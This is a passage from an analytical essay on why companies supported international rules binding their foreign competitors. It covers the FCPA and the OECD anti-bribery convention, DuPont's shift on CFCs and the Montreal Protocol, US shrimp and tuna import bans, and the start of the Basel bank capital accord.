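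The dilemma also depends on the bribe coming out of the firm's profit. Lady notes that firms usually charged the customer more to recover it. If they can recover all of it, they lose nothing when everyone bribes, and taxpayers in the buyer's country bear the whole cost. The American firm would then gain as much from repeal as from a treaty.

The foreign firm no longer faced the dilemma once the FCPA was in place. It was earning $80 million and would earn only $50 million under a treaty. Gutterman (2008), in *Domestic Sources of State Compliance with International Law*, argues that less efficient firms would be no worse off if all bribery stopped, because they lose their advantage anyway once everyone bribes. But not everyone was free to bribe, because the FCPA bound American firms. Daniel Tarullo, the chief US negotiator, recalled a European official telling him in 1994 that his country's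 companies needed an edge over more efficient American competitors. Tarullo had an interest in telling that story, but if it is accurate, those companies expected to lose from a treaty.

Foreign firms also had to compete with each other, which could change their view. If several firms are free to bribe and one is not, each of the bribers gains from a treaty once the bribe costs more than

100 / (n + 1)

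percent of the contract's profit, where n is the number of firms free to bribe. With one such firm the threshold is 50 percent, and with five it is about 17 percent. In the example, where the bribe costs 20 percent, five bribing firms would each gain slightly from a treaty. The more companies France, Germany and Japan had bidding against one another, the better the case for a joint ban, as long as the firms were really paying for the bribes themselves.

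### General Electric changes sides

General Electric (GE) made the clearest switch. The Justice Department alleged that GE had paid $11 million in bribes to sell aircraft engines to Israel, a deal that brought in $300 million. GE settled the case in 1992 for $68.5 million. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, decided to set up internal controls to stop it from happening again. Michael Gadbaw, a former GE official, told Brewster that Welch saw corruption as a quality problem, to be prevented the same way as engine failures.

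Once GE had decided to obey the rule strictly, it wanted its competitors to do the same. It lobbied the US government for a treaty and took a leading part in the International Chamber of Commerce, which pressed other governments to agree to one. GE and like-minded companies also supported Transparency International.

Brewster names Boeing and Merck alongside GE as companies that came to favour stronger enforcement everywhere, but she gives few details of what they did. Their clearest public act was a May 1998 letter to Senator Paul Sarbanes, in which the chief executives of 35 companies, including all three, urged the Senate to ratify the convention quickly. They warned that less committed countries might use American delay to undermine it. Ministers had signed the treaty five months earlier, so the letter is evidence that the companies supported ratification, but little evidence of who had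 pushed for negotiations.

Signing a letter also takes much less effort than years of lobbying. The signatories included the railway company CSX and the broadcaster CBS, which presumably depended little on foreign government contracts. Ingersoll-Rand's chief executive signed too, 17 years after the company's representative had asked Congress to let the President suspend the ban.

The trade associations changed sides in much the same way. Fritz Heimann, who chaired Transparency International's US branch, told the Senate in June 1998 that major business groups overwhelmingly supported the convention. All five groups he named had belonged to the Business Coalition on Trade in 1987. The coalition's sixth member, the US Chamber of Commerce, was not on his list, and in 2010 it was still calling for a weaker FCPA.

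Fear of prosecution probably contributed to US exporters' support for the treaty. Pieth, Low and Bonucci (2014), in *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, say that cases against Goodyear, GE and Lockheed convinced US companies that the FCPA was permanent. But neither Goodyear nor Lockheed signed the 1998 letter, so prosecution did not always make a company a public advocate.

### How European governments came round

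The United States had sought an agreement since before the FCPA existed. In 1975 the Senate voted unanimously to pursue rules on bribery through trade talks. Negotiations at the UN broke down over Cold War rivalries and disputes between rich and poor countries, including whether to treat all payments to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. The World Trade Organization (WTO) later avoided the subject. Abbott (2001), in *Rule-Making in the WTO*, attributes this largely to the political incentives of the main governments rather than to the organisation. Other countries wanted trade concessions in return for a bribery rule, and US negotiators refused to make them.

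The OECD was a smaller group that included most of the competitors US exporters cared about. Talks began there in 1989, with junior delegates and little urgency. Pieth and colleagues suspect that the first Bush administration would have accepted a refusal and used it as a reason to weaken or abolish the FCPA. Other countries had reason to worry about losing the American ban, since their companies benefited from it.

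The Clinton administration pushed much harder from 1993. In May 1994 OECD members agreed to a recommendation to take "effective measures" against foreign bribery. It was not binding and largely didn't specify the measures, but it committed governments to review each other's progress. The recommendation on tax deductions followed in 1996, when members also accepted that they needed to make foreign bribery a crime.

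Governments still disagreed about how to outlaw foreign bribery. The United States and most of the working group planned for each country to pass its own law on an agreed pattern. In 1997 France and Germany instead proposed a binding treaty, which Germany preferred to negotiate at the UN and France at the WTO. A treaty would have been a stronger commitment, but given the record of both organisations, negotiating it there could have delayed matters for years. The compromise was to negotiate the treaty at the OECD, with tight deadlines. Negotiators produced a first draft that summer, and ministers signed the convention on 17 December.

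Governments also feared losing contracts if they acted before their competitors, so the convention would take effect only after five of the ten largest exporting countries, accounting for at least 60 percent of those ten countries' combined exports, had ratified it. Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States ratified in 1998, and the convention entered into force on 15 February 1999.

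European governments had become more willing to agree for several reasons. Corruption scandals in Italy, Germany, France and Belgium had made it risky for politicians to seem tolerant of bribery. Economists had also changed their minds. In the 1960s some had argued that bribes helped businesses get around bad bureaucracies, but by the mid-1990s evidence was growing that corruption held back development. The World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a "cancer" in 1996. Transparency International, which grew out of a dispute inside the World Bank over corruption, took these arguments to governments and sceptical executives. Near the end of the negotiations it drafted a letter of support that the heads of large international companies signed.

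Lady and Davis disagree about how much American pressure added. Lady argues that moral and economic appeals failed to move countries such as France and Britain, and that the United States then resorted to coercion. Kantor, for example, considered trade sanctions in 1996. Davis concludes nearly the opposite, that arguments about morality and development succeeded where appeals to other countries' economic interests had failed. The scandals, the new research and the American pressure all came within a few years, so it is hard to tell which account is right. But coercion alone doesn't explain why France and Germany asked for a more binding agreement than the one on offer, unless they were only trying to delay.

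### Why repeal failed, and how much lobbying explains

Gutterman argues that efforts to weaken the FCPA failed because politicians could not defend bribery in public. Chafee repeatedly assured witnesses that he did not condone it, and one executive opened his testimony by saying that his firm did not favour bribery. Heimann told Gutterman that no member of Congress would want an opponent to be able to say that the member had "voted in favor of committing bribery".

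The legislative record mostly supports this. The law was easiest to weaken where nobody had to justify doing so. The Senate passed Chafee's bill, but by a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted, and the changes that became law in 1988 took up six pages of a trade act of about 400. Still, a much weaker law might have passed in the early 1980s if two House chairmen had been less determined, so public distaste for bribery did not guarantee the outcome.

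Brewster thinks the explanation must also account for how much the domestic rule cost companies. Successive administrations kept enforcement light while they sought a treaty, which gave business much of what it wanted from repeal. A President can do this without a vote in Congress, as President Trump showed when he paused enforcement in 2025. But light enforcement should also have reduced companies' interest in a treaty, because they had little reason to extend a rule that cost them little. That fits GE's change of course after a large penalty, as well as the early OECD talks, which Pieth and colleagues say the private sector mostly ignored.

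*Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal 2002) argues that people who objected to bribery on principle and companies that wanted fair competition used different methods, and that the convention needed both. The combination also limited US negotiators. According to Lady, Abbott and Snidal argue that the United States could not threaten to relax its own law, the FCPA, if other countries refused to act, because American voters would not have accepted it. Pieth and colleagues dispute Abbott and Snidal's account of the early OECD talks. If foreign governments did fear that the FCPA might be abolished, that fear may have put some pressure on them even without an explicit threat.

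The Senate had asked for a treaty in 1975, so business lobbying does not explain where the idea came from. Lobbying had more to do with the instruction to negotiate in the 1988 act, which Congress included in response to complaints about unfair competition. After that, the change of administration in 1993 seems to have mattered more than any change in what companies wanted. Pieth and colleagues nonetheless call the lobbying by American business instrumental, which makes sense because the US government would have struggled to persuade other countries to copy the FCPA while its own exporters were still attacking it.

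American companies probably had less influence on foreign governments than on their own. GE could argue for the treaty in the International Chamber of Commerce, but many European companies remained sceptical. Domestic scandals gave the French and German governments a reason to act that American companies could not have given them. Agreeing to the treaty also did not always require much of governments. Britain ratified it in 1998 without passing any new law against foreign bribery.

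## Why DuPont and other US producers backed global limits on CFCs

Under the FCPA, US exporters lost contracts that foreign firms could then win. The first US rule on CFCs also reduced American companies' sales, but mainly by shrinking their home market. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed further rules for years. In 1986 it endorsed a worldwide limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. People who have studied the case disagree about why it changed its position, and the dates rule out some of the simpler explanations.

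### The spray-can ban

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, to blow plastic foam, and later to clean circuit boards. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

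In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and stratospheric ozone blocks most of the radiation that causes skin cancer. At the time, spray cans accounted for over half of US use of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12.

Consumers reacted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies banned nearly all aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Belgium also banned them (Nangle 1989, *Stratospheric Ozone*). The European Economic Community only cut aerosol use by 30 percent from its 1976 level and agreed not to add production capacity.

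Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that the unilateral ban cost US manufacturers 20 percent of the global market. This probably overstates the law's effect, since customers were already leaving. European producers did not take over the lost sales, because American spray cans now used other propellants. CFCs were also expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies mostly made them near their customers. The lasting damage was to profits, because US factories had too much capacity and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade.

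European factories kept their largest market. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989) reports that they made 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, while US factories made 238,000 tonnes. The European factories exported about 111,000 tonnes.

### Fighting the next rule

In October 1980 the EPA proposed freezing emissions from the remaining uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and the companies that bought from them, to resist the proposal.

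The Alliance soon faced little threat of new regulation. The Reagan administration did not want new rules, and reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 percent. The EPA told Congress in 1983 that it had no immediate plans to regulate further. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while they could still buy CFCs.

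Opponents of further US rules could point to the spray-can ban as proof that acting alone didn't work. Commerce Department officials made this case in March 1987, in questions for a White House meeting now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (1987). They wrote that the ban had not reduced emissions, that Europe still used CFCs in sprays, and that a second unilateral rule would be no more successful and could seriously hurt US industry. They were right about emissions only in the long run. Reported output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, but growth in other countries and other uses brought it back to 806,000 by 1987.

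A lawsuit and its settlement made it much harder to block a domestic rule. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA. Under a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, the agency had to propose rules for any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. The group argued that the EPA had already made that judgement in its 1980 proposal. In the settlement, the agency agreed to propose rules or justify doing nothing by May 1987, a deadline later moved to December.

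In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was unknown, but it drew far more public attention than a gradual global decline could have.

### What DuPont asked for in 1986

Maxwell and Briscoe reconstructed the change of position partly with help from DuPont officials. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively. DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over its customers and waited for the Alliance to announce a change of position before announcing its own.

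DuPont then set out its views in a statement circulated with a letter dated 26 September 1986. It still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions. But output had returned to its mid-1970s level, and scientists could not say how much growth was safe, so the company thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide. It argued that only international cooperation would work, because CFC controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions". It backed a protocol to the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty on the ozone layer that contained no controls. It also wanted any further US regulation to be consistent with international agreements.

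DuPont asked for a limit on growth. EPA officials said that stopping chlorine from building up in the atmosphere would take an immediate 85 percent cut. The agency and environmental groups wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. On the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty's cuts were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The Alliance warned that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion by 2000.

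DuPont supported the protocol anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it did so because its officials preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to stricter and faster rules at home. The company was asking for a rule that was both milder and extended to foreign competitors, which resembles what Meckling calls hedging.

The administration shared part of this aim. A memo to the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), gives two reasons for seeking an early agreement. The US accounted for only 27 percent of world CFC use, so it could not protect the ozone layer by acting alone. A treaty would also spare US industry the disadvantages of the unilateral rules that the Clean Air Act might require.

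### Why European producers resisted

In February 1987, Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, accused some European governments and chemical companies of trying to prolong the talks. West Germany was ready to seek a 50 percent cut, but Britain was at the other extreme, and the Community had to agree on a common position. In later testimony in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick blamed Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, which wanted to protect their markets and put off the cost of switching. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans found a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was a party to the dispute, but Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, agrees that Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

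European producers also suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had made a breakthrough on substitutes. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a global limit, but only one that left room for some growth.

Yet the early cuts were easier for Europe than for the United States. Spray cans accounted for 53 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community used in 1986 (136,000 of 259,000 tonnes). Europe could therefore halve its use of these two compounds by switching to propellants that Americans had been using for years. The United States used only about 8,000 tonnes in sprays in 1985, and eliminating that would have achieved about 7 percent of the reduction needed to halve its use. The rest would have had to come from refrigeration, foam and solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace.

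Some people in the American debate wanted every country to eliminate non-essential sprays first and then cut by equal percentages. Others replied that countries with unrestricted aerosol use would never agree. The protocol measured every country's cuts from 1986 levels, which gave US producers no credit for the 1978 ban. If anything, complying would at first cost European producers less than American ones. Their costs would therefore fall far short of the "more than twice" condition for a bound firm to come out ahead. If DuPont expected the treaty to leave it better off than before, it must have been counting on something other than its competitors' compliance costs.

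### The bargain and the penalty for staying out

Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut it by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. The treaty weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a country's total is

CFC-11 + CFC-12 + 0.8 × CFC-113 + CFC-114 + 0.6 × CFC-115

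where each name stands for the quantity in kilograms. A country could choose which of them to cut as long as the total stayed under its limit. Halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay for ten years.

A limit of this kind invites countries to stay out and supply everyone else. The protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that did not join:

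- Within a year of its taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members.
- Within three years, they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners, and ban imports of these a year later unless they objected to the list.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.
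- From 1993, a member that exported the chemicals to a non-member could no longer subtract those exports from its own consumption.

The penalty was large because the CFCs in a refrigerator are worth very little compared with the refrigerator. A country that stayed out of the agreement to keep its cheap coolant could lose export markets for whole industries. Nangle, drawing on an EPA analysis, concludes that few industrialised countries could afford this. The penalty also gave South Korea, Brazil and Mexico a strong reason to join, since they were exporting more and more goods that contained CFCs. The poorest countries had little to lose because they exported almost no such goods.

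A country that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied fully with the controls. This mattered for Taiwan, which could not join because it was no longer in the United Nations.

Nobody could be sure the product bans would work. Commerce Department officials thought that tracing CFC-containing components through products assembled elsewhere "borders on the impossible". The threat of bans was also not enough for China and India, which were still outside the treaty in 1989 and were apparently waiting for help with the cost of new technology. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. The fund and the import bans together brought in China in 1991 and India in 1992, though either measure alone might not have been enough.

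In December 1987, the EPA proposed domestic rules that matched the treaty's limits, as American producers had asked. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported that the Alliance praised the decision. Lee Thomas, the agency's head, argued that if the United States imposed the limits independently, some countries might decide they didn't need to join the treaty.

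### From refusal to exit in three weeks

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper that accuses the company of denial and delay.

Later that month an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior managers agreed within a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, set the turn of the century as the target and urged all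 countries to ratify the protocol faster.

DuPont promised to phase out CFCs only as substitutes became available, and in a 1992 newspaper advertisement it promised an early end to sales only in the United States and other developed countries.

### Three explanations for the change

DuPont says it followed the science. A company witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) described the phase-out as voluntary, unilateral and based on the panel's findings.

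The dates best support the explanation that new evidence prompted DuPont's decision in March 1988. The company changed its answer within three weeks, and the panel's findings came out in between. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already committed to substitutes in 1986, so the panel only sped up a decision already made. Managers also expected the findings to bring tighter rules. The head of external affairs warned that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. These are good reasons to announce quickly, but they all depend on the new findings.

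Science explains less of DuPont's decision in 1986 to back an international limit on CFCs. In its statement that September, the company said that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and it did not mention the Antarctic hole. DuPont's scientists had learned more about the risk of continued growth in CFCs, which can explain why the company accepted a limit but not why the limit had to be international.

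The fear that only US producers would be regulated helps explain DuPont's support for a treaty. The EPA was under a court deadline, and the company's scientist and the Alliance's director both expected strict domestic rules. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support also depended on assurances that the treaty's terms would not give European producers an advantage. In 1980 the EPA was also threatening a unilateral rule, but DuPont thought it could defeat the rule and did not campaign for a treaty. By 1986 its chances of blocking regulation were much worse.

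But DuPont's later behavior does not fit a company whose main concern was being bound alone. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. President Bush then announced that the United States would unilaterally stop production by the end of 1995, five years ahead of the treaty date. By then DuPont was selling the replacements or building plants to make them.

The remaining explanation is that the producers expected to profit from those replacements. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become commodities with thin margins. The substitutes were harder to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large firms could compete. But no customer would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1986 DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided an incentive to commercialise them. Glas later called it a tremendous opportunity that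 70 percent of a $3 billion market was about to be "regulated out of existence".

The size of the opportunity depended on the price of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe say they were expected to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, while DuPont's public estimate was two to five times. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). A producer that sold 40 percent of its old volume would double its revenue at five times the old price, but lose a fifth of its revenue at twice the old price.

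A limit could also have made CFCs more profitable. According to one industry estimate, their real price would double or triple within three years of a freeze. The EPA disagreed because it thought users could cut consumption by 30 percent for less than 15 cents per kilogram. It believed only a cut of 50 percent or more would raise prices enough to bring in substitutes. If the EPA was right, the freeze that DuPont wanted in 1986 was a poor way to create a market for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe answer that customers would start looking for alternatives once they knew supply could not grow.

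The record counts against the strongest version of the profit explanation, that DuPont had a secret lead over its rivals in developing CFC substitutes. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and said in 1986 that it needed about five years to bring them to market. Falkner reports that it had spent some $70 million on them in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. It then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor, but still expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, only months before ICI. Producers from around the world also pooled their safety testing of substitutes from late 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe treat the large chemical companies as joint winners and the small producers, especially in developing countries, as the losers.

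Different motives explain these decisions. In 1986 the threat of domestic rules seems to have mattered most, with the prospect of substitutes making a limit easier to accept. New evidence prompted the 1988 announcement. Commercial interest best explains the push for speed in 1991, when DuPont had substitutes to sell and removing its own cheap CFCs from the market would reduce competition for them.

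DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from restricted CFC supplies and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute in production.

### The same argument over the replacements

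HCFCs still destroy some ozone, while hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) destroy none but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments had to decide how long companies could sell each, and producers' positions depended on which they had invested in. DuPont and Atochem invested in both and resisted early limits on HCFCs. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. Falkner describes a near reversal of the old roles in the early 1990s, when European governments other than France pushed for faster limits on HCFCs than the United States did.

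By 2007 DuPont wanted faster limits too. McFarland told Congress that the treaty let developing countries increase their HCFC use freely until 2015, then hold it steady until a full phase-out in 2040. He asked for earlier, gradual cuts in those countries and a faster phase-out in rich ones. He also objected to a Chinese request for carbon credits for newer HCFC-22 plants. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, and these credits were worth more than the HCFC-22 itself. McFarland argued on environmental grounds, but the credits would also have subsidised DuPont's competitors.

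In the same testimony he proposed a US cap on HFCs. A year earlier DuPont had announced that it had found alternatives to HFC-134a for car air conditioners, with about 3 percent of its warming effect. As in 1991, the company asked for limits on a product when it had a replacement ready.

Countries agreed to reduce HFCs in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which cuts US production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. DuPont (2022) supported ratifying the amendment, but its interest had changed because it had spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015. It was now a buyer that had already invested in removing HFCs from its insulation foams to comply with US and Canadian rules. Ratification would cost such a company little. Staying out could cost exporters more, because from 2033 the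 amendment bars members from trading HFCs with countries that have not joined.

### Compliance and the CFC-11 violation

Governments quickly tightened the original treaty. In 1990 they agreed to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and they later brought the date forward. According to McFarland, developed countries took four and a half years to phase out halons and six and a half for CFCs, except for exempted essential uses. The number of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. By 2007, 191 countries had ratified the protocol.

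The best-known violation occurred in a country that belonged to the treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Annual emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 percent of the global rise. Makers of insulating foam were the likely users, since CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

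China had ratified the protocol, so the restrictions on trade with non-members did not apply to it. Its government increased inspections and enforcement after the findings became public. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, their level before 2013.

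## How governments get foreign competitors covered: import bans, bank access and chip tools

Foreign governments accepted limits on CFCs partly because the Montreal Protocol threatened the exports of countries that did not join. The United States has made many such threats, often without a treaty, and some worked much better than others.

### When other countries adopt American rules

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied these threats in her 2000 book *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, and Stevis describes her argument in detail in a review of the same title. DeSombre looked at US rules on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries, and asked which of them the United States tried to get other countries to adopt and which of those attempts succeeded.

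DeSombre found no case in which either the regulated industry or environmentalists got an attempt to extend a domestic rule to foreign competitors going without the other. Borrowing Yandle's terms, she calls the industry "bootleggers" and the environmentalists "Baptists". Environmentalists usually act first and win a domestic rule over an industry's objections, which gives the industry a reason to want its foreign competitors covered. DeSombre advises environmentalists to consider which companies a domestic rule would turn into useful allies.

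*Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) examined the history of 13 US laws that threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. It found that a domestic or international rule had put the US industries involved at a disproportionate disadvantage, and concluded that the laws were not simply attempts to keep out foreign competition.

To explain why some attempts succeeded, she compared reasons a foreign government might give in. Governments responded no better to policies that had come out of international negotiations, which suggests that a rule's perceived legitimacy made little difference. Wanting the environmental benefits also seemed to matter little in her cases. Threats mattered more, especially when the United States was a major market for the product and adopting the rule cost little compared with losing that market. The clearest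 success among her cases was ozone, and the clearest failure was an effort to influence tuna fishing inside other countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts.

Suppose a country sells $50 million of shrimp a year to the United States and could sell it elsewhere only at a 20 percent discount. A US ban would cost it $10 million a year. If complying with the US rule costs $4 million, the country should comply once it thinks the chance of a ban is above 40 percent. If it sells only $15 million of shrimp to the United States, a ban would cost it $3 million, so it should refuse to comply even if the ban is certain.

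An industry's support makes a threat of sanctions more credible. Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so the target can hope that country will back down. But a ban on foreign shrimp helps American shrimpers, who will complain if their government doesn't carry it out. DeSombre found that attempts succeeded most often when the country making the threat had the most to gain from imposing the sanction.

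Stevis thinks DeSombre's book neglects the government's own aims. A government might want its sanctions to fail if they would damage a trading system it values. He also doubts that other countries can do what the United States does, since less powerful ones mostly have to adjust to rules made elsewhere. Because the book's method tends to pick out disputes, it may miss countries that adopted a rule willingly, which would make environmental self-interest look less important than it is.

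The finding that every attempt had two sets of supporters is also less surprising than it sounds. She counted an attempt when Congress passed legislation, and Congress seldom passes a law that only one interest group wants.

### Import bans: shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles can drown in the nets that shrimp trawlers pull along the seabed. A turtle excluder device is a grid of bars inside the net that lets shrimp through but directs turtles to an opening, where they escape. In 1987 the US government required many trawlers in the Gulf of Mexico and off the south-east coast to use these devices. Shrimpers said they would lose part of their catch. Their allies in Congress delayed the rule, and in the summer of 1989 shrimpers blockaded ports in Texas and Louisiana.

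That November, Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles. Senator John Breaux of Louisiana, who had defended the shrimpers against the domestic rule, sponsored the import law. From May 1991, a country could sell wild-caught shrimp to the United States only if the U.S. government certified that the country protected turtles about as well as the United States did, or that its fishing posed no threat to them.

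The State Department first applied the law only to countries in the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to comply. Environmental groups, joined by a Georgia fishermen's association, sued to have it applied worldwide. They won in December 1995, which left Asian exporters about four months to comply. The lawsuit fits DeSombre's account of the coalition. But the coalition had to sue because the government had its own aims and had been enforcing the law as narrowly as it could, which supports Stevis's criticism.

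India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Thailand already required the devices and had won certification, so it objected more to the method than to the cost. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country may restrict imports to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, and that sea turtles qualify. But it found that the United States had applied its law unfairly, because it insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own and negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.

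The United States kept the import ban but offered to negotiate and agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well. Malaysia challenged the revised policy and lost in 2001. So a government can use an import ban to extend its rules on how products are made to foreign producers, but it has to make a serious effort to negotiate and can't insist on its own methods.

More than a dozen countries adopted the devices, but this did little for American shrimpers. The ban exempted farmed shrimp because there are no sea turtles in the ponds, so it couldn't raise costs for foreign farms, which were supplying more and more of the imports. Prices fell in the early 2000s. The shrimpers then asked for tariffs on shrimp sold at unfairly low prices, and in 2005 the US government imposed them on shrimp from six countries.

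The dispute over tuna and dolphins went differently because most of the bound firms left. In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and crews caught the tuna by setting nets around both. US law limited how many dolphins American boats could kill and later banned tuna from countries whose boats killed many more. A court ordered an embargo on Mexican tuna in 1990. Trade panels ruled against the United States in 1991 and 1994, but before the WTO existed a single country could block a ruling, and neither took effect.

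By then, most American boats had moved to the western Pacific or changed flags, so few US fishers had much to gain from the embargo. The large US canners had also stopped buying tuna caught around dolphins. The countries still fishing in the area agreed to limits, with an observer on every large boat, and signed a treaty in 1998. Dolphin deaths fell from more than 130,000 in 1986 to about 2,000 in 1998. Environmental groups and consumers kept up the pressure with little help from firms bound by the US rules. This seems to conflict with the idea that extending rules to foreign competitors always takes both campaigners and bound firms, although an industry coalition may still have mattered when Congress wrote the law.

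### Access to New York and London: bank capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail, but shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. If shareholders want 15 percent a year and depositors want 8 percent, a loan funded with 6 percent capital costs the bank 8.42 percent a year, and one funded with 3 percent capital costs 8.21 percent. On a $100 million loan the difference is $210,000 a year, which could decide which bank gets the business. The true difference is probably smaller, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank.

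In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and other Latin American countries soon had similar trouble. The largest US banks had lent the region more than their total capital. The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors. According to an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Congress agreed but demanded higher capital requirements for banks. US bankers replied that laxer rules already gave foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, an advantage, and that tighter US rules would increase it.

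The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 required US regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. According to the Cato article, Congress made higher requirements depend on an international agreement. But regulators set a common minimum of 5.5 percent of a bank's total assets in 1985, while talks with other countries were making little progress. The banks had asked not to be bound until their foreign rivals were, and the new minimum gave them a stronger reason to want an agreement.

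The talks took place in the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from 12 countries. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced that they had agreed on their own standard. They supervised the two most important centres of international banking and could apply the standard to foreign banks that wanted to operate there. Japan and the other members had to either help write a wider agreement or let their banks face the US-British rules. The committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

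The accord required banks to satisfy

capital / (sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8 percent

by the end of 1992. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, home mortgages 50 percent and debt of rich countries' governments zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but only $4 million for the same amount of mortgages. Japanese banks owned many shares that they had bought cheaply years earlier. Japan won a concession that let them count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on those shares as capital.

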